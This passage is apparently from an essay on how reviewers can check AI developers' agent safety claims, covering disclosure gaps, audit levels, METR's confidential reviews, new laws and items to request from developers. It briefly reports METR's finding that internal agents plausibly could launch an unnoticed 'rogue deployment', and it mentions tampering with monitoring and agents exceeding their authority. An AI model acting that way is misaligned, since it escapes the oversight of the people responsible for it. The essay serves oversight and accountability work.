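Evaluations and release decisions are just as hard to see from outside. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees' use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, then restored limited access. For release decisions, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal advisory group recommend safeguards. Company leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. A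 reviewer who knows this procedure still has to ask how often the leaders have rejected the advice, and whether an employee who stops an expensive run by mistake gets into trouble.

### What developers disclose about their agents

Most developers publish far less than OpenAI. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose 30 of 95 candidates for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, selecting widely used agents that can do general-purpose work with limited supervision. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information as of December 31, 2025, and a second annotator checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

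The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. The main results on safety were:

- 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.
- Nine had documents that described a sandbox or virtual machine.
- Three had documented third-party tests: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. For another 23, the researchers found no information about such tests.
- Four had system cards (reports on a system's abilities and risks) specific to the agent rather than only its model: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies counts only two.)

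These figures count disclosures, so they don't show that 21 agents have no sandbox. Like Zhu and colleagues, the Index separates missing information ("None found") from confirmed absence ("None"). The researchers didn't test the agents, and they acknowledge that public documents may not mention internal evaluations.

Code can fill some of these gaps. Seven of the 30 agents had an open harness or framework, so a reviewer could check that code for a sandbox that the documents don't mention. Code also shows details that documents often omit, such as what happens when a check times out, and it can contradict a written description, as it did for OpenCode's edit tool.

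Documents can cover practices that the code doesn't. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, although Anthropic keeps its source closed. A reviewer needs both code and documents. The Codex repository, for example, contains an approval classifier, but a reviewer could learn only from a document that OpenAI generally requires its employees to use automatic review when they work with Codex. Neither source would show how many employees comply.

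### What each level of audit can establish

Someone has to check whether the documents are true. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits by independent organisations with access to confidential information. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says about itself.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
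|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Testing over a few weeks found no glaring problem in this system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, full safety cases; interviews with staff | The company ran its evaluations as described and followed its release procedure in the cases examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sustained concealment |
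| 3: high | Every model, system and decision over several years, including relevant internal messages | The company has no undisclosed major training runs, and its safety claims hold up | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

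A level 1 auditor could know less about a harness than someone who has read the Codex repository, because API access to a model doesn't include the harness's source code. Moving from level 1 to level 2 matters most for claims about practice, because the auditor can then compare the written procedure with records of what people did.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as the minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They wrote in January 2026 that level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible with existing methods. Even a level 2 audit is better at finding mistakes than at finding fraud, so its conclusion should include the auditor's assumption that the company was not actively deceiving them.

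### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, carried out several reviews with company access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

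METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. That conclusion depends on unreleased models and on how well each company monitors them, so a reader could not have reached it from the harness code alone.

In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

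METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report using the private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement suggests that METR did more than endorse Anthropic's account.

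However, readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material, and it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

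None of these reviews was an audit of Claude Code's permission system, so they don't show whether Anthropic tests its harness well.

### What the law requires

Most of the new laws require disclosure rather than access to code. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, but it gives outsiders no right to read source code. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

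New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditors may not read the harness, so a reviewer should check an audit's scope before citing it.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest on source code. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If those are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It may request access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

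Two limits make this less useful for judging an agent. Article 92 concerns access to the model, so a provider could argue that the harness is a separate product. The Act also requires officials to keep source code confidential, so the public might learn the Commission's conclusion without seeing the code.

The documents that companies write for regulators have limits too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI intends to meet the California and EU requirements. It covers models released to the public, but covers internal models only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI (2026) adds that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. A reviewer who read only the legal document could therefore underestimate what OpenAI does.

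### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons not to disclose everything. A monitoring rule, for example, may be easier to evade once it is public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

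Sharing secrets with an auditor also gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

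Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These amounts are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but they could be more than the volunteers who maintain an open-source harness can afford. Audits also take staff time, since engineers have to answer the auditor's questions.

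The auditors reply that other industries already manage these risks. Companies show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers, often in "clean rooms" where people can study documents but not take them away. The engineers who reviewed Toyota's code worked under similar restrictions. An AI developer can also lend auditors monitored computers, divide sensitive material among several teams and make them liable for leaks. The METR team used Anthropic's offices and equipment, which shows that part of this is practical. That arrangement also reduces the need to keep secrets on METR's own systems.

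Brundage and colleagues would also let an auditor draw an adverse inference (a conclusion against the company) when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An outside reviewer still can't treat a developer's silence as an admission.

Security and trade secrets therefore justify controlling who sees the evidence, but not withholding it from everyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* itself calls for public institutions to run evaluations before release and support independent assessments. The harder dispute is over who decides what the public may read afterwards. If the developer has the final say, as Anthropic did, the auditor should at least be free to disclose that something important is missing.

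### Ten items to request

A reviewer who gets some access should ask first for the items most likely to change a claim about practice:

1. *Incident timelines, including near-misses.* How long did it take to detect each problem, decide what to do and stop the agent?
2. *Release decision records.* Has a safety concern ever delayed or cancelled a release, and how often have leaders overruled their advisers?
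3. *Complete evaluation results for the agent in its shipped configuration.* How often does it exceed its authority, and did the developer leave out unfavourable tests?
4. *Monitoring coverage and a random sample of alerts.* Which sessions does the developer monitor, and what happens after an alert?
5. *Reports from people hired to attack the permission system.* What did they try, what succeeded and what did the developer leave unfixed?
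6. *Records of emergency stops and drills.* Who can stop a run without asking a manager, and has anyone done it?
7. *Private interviews with engineers and safety staff.* Do people follow the written procedures when a deadline is close?
8. *The full log of vulnerability reports, including rejected ones.* How long did the developer know about each flaw, and why did it dismiss some of them?
9. *Dated records of remote flags and server-delivered prompts.* Which safeguards did customers have on a particular day?
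10. *The current safety case, with a list of redactions.* Which assumptions does the developer rely on, and what evidence would make it stop?
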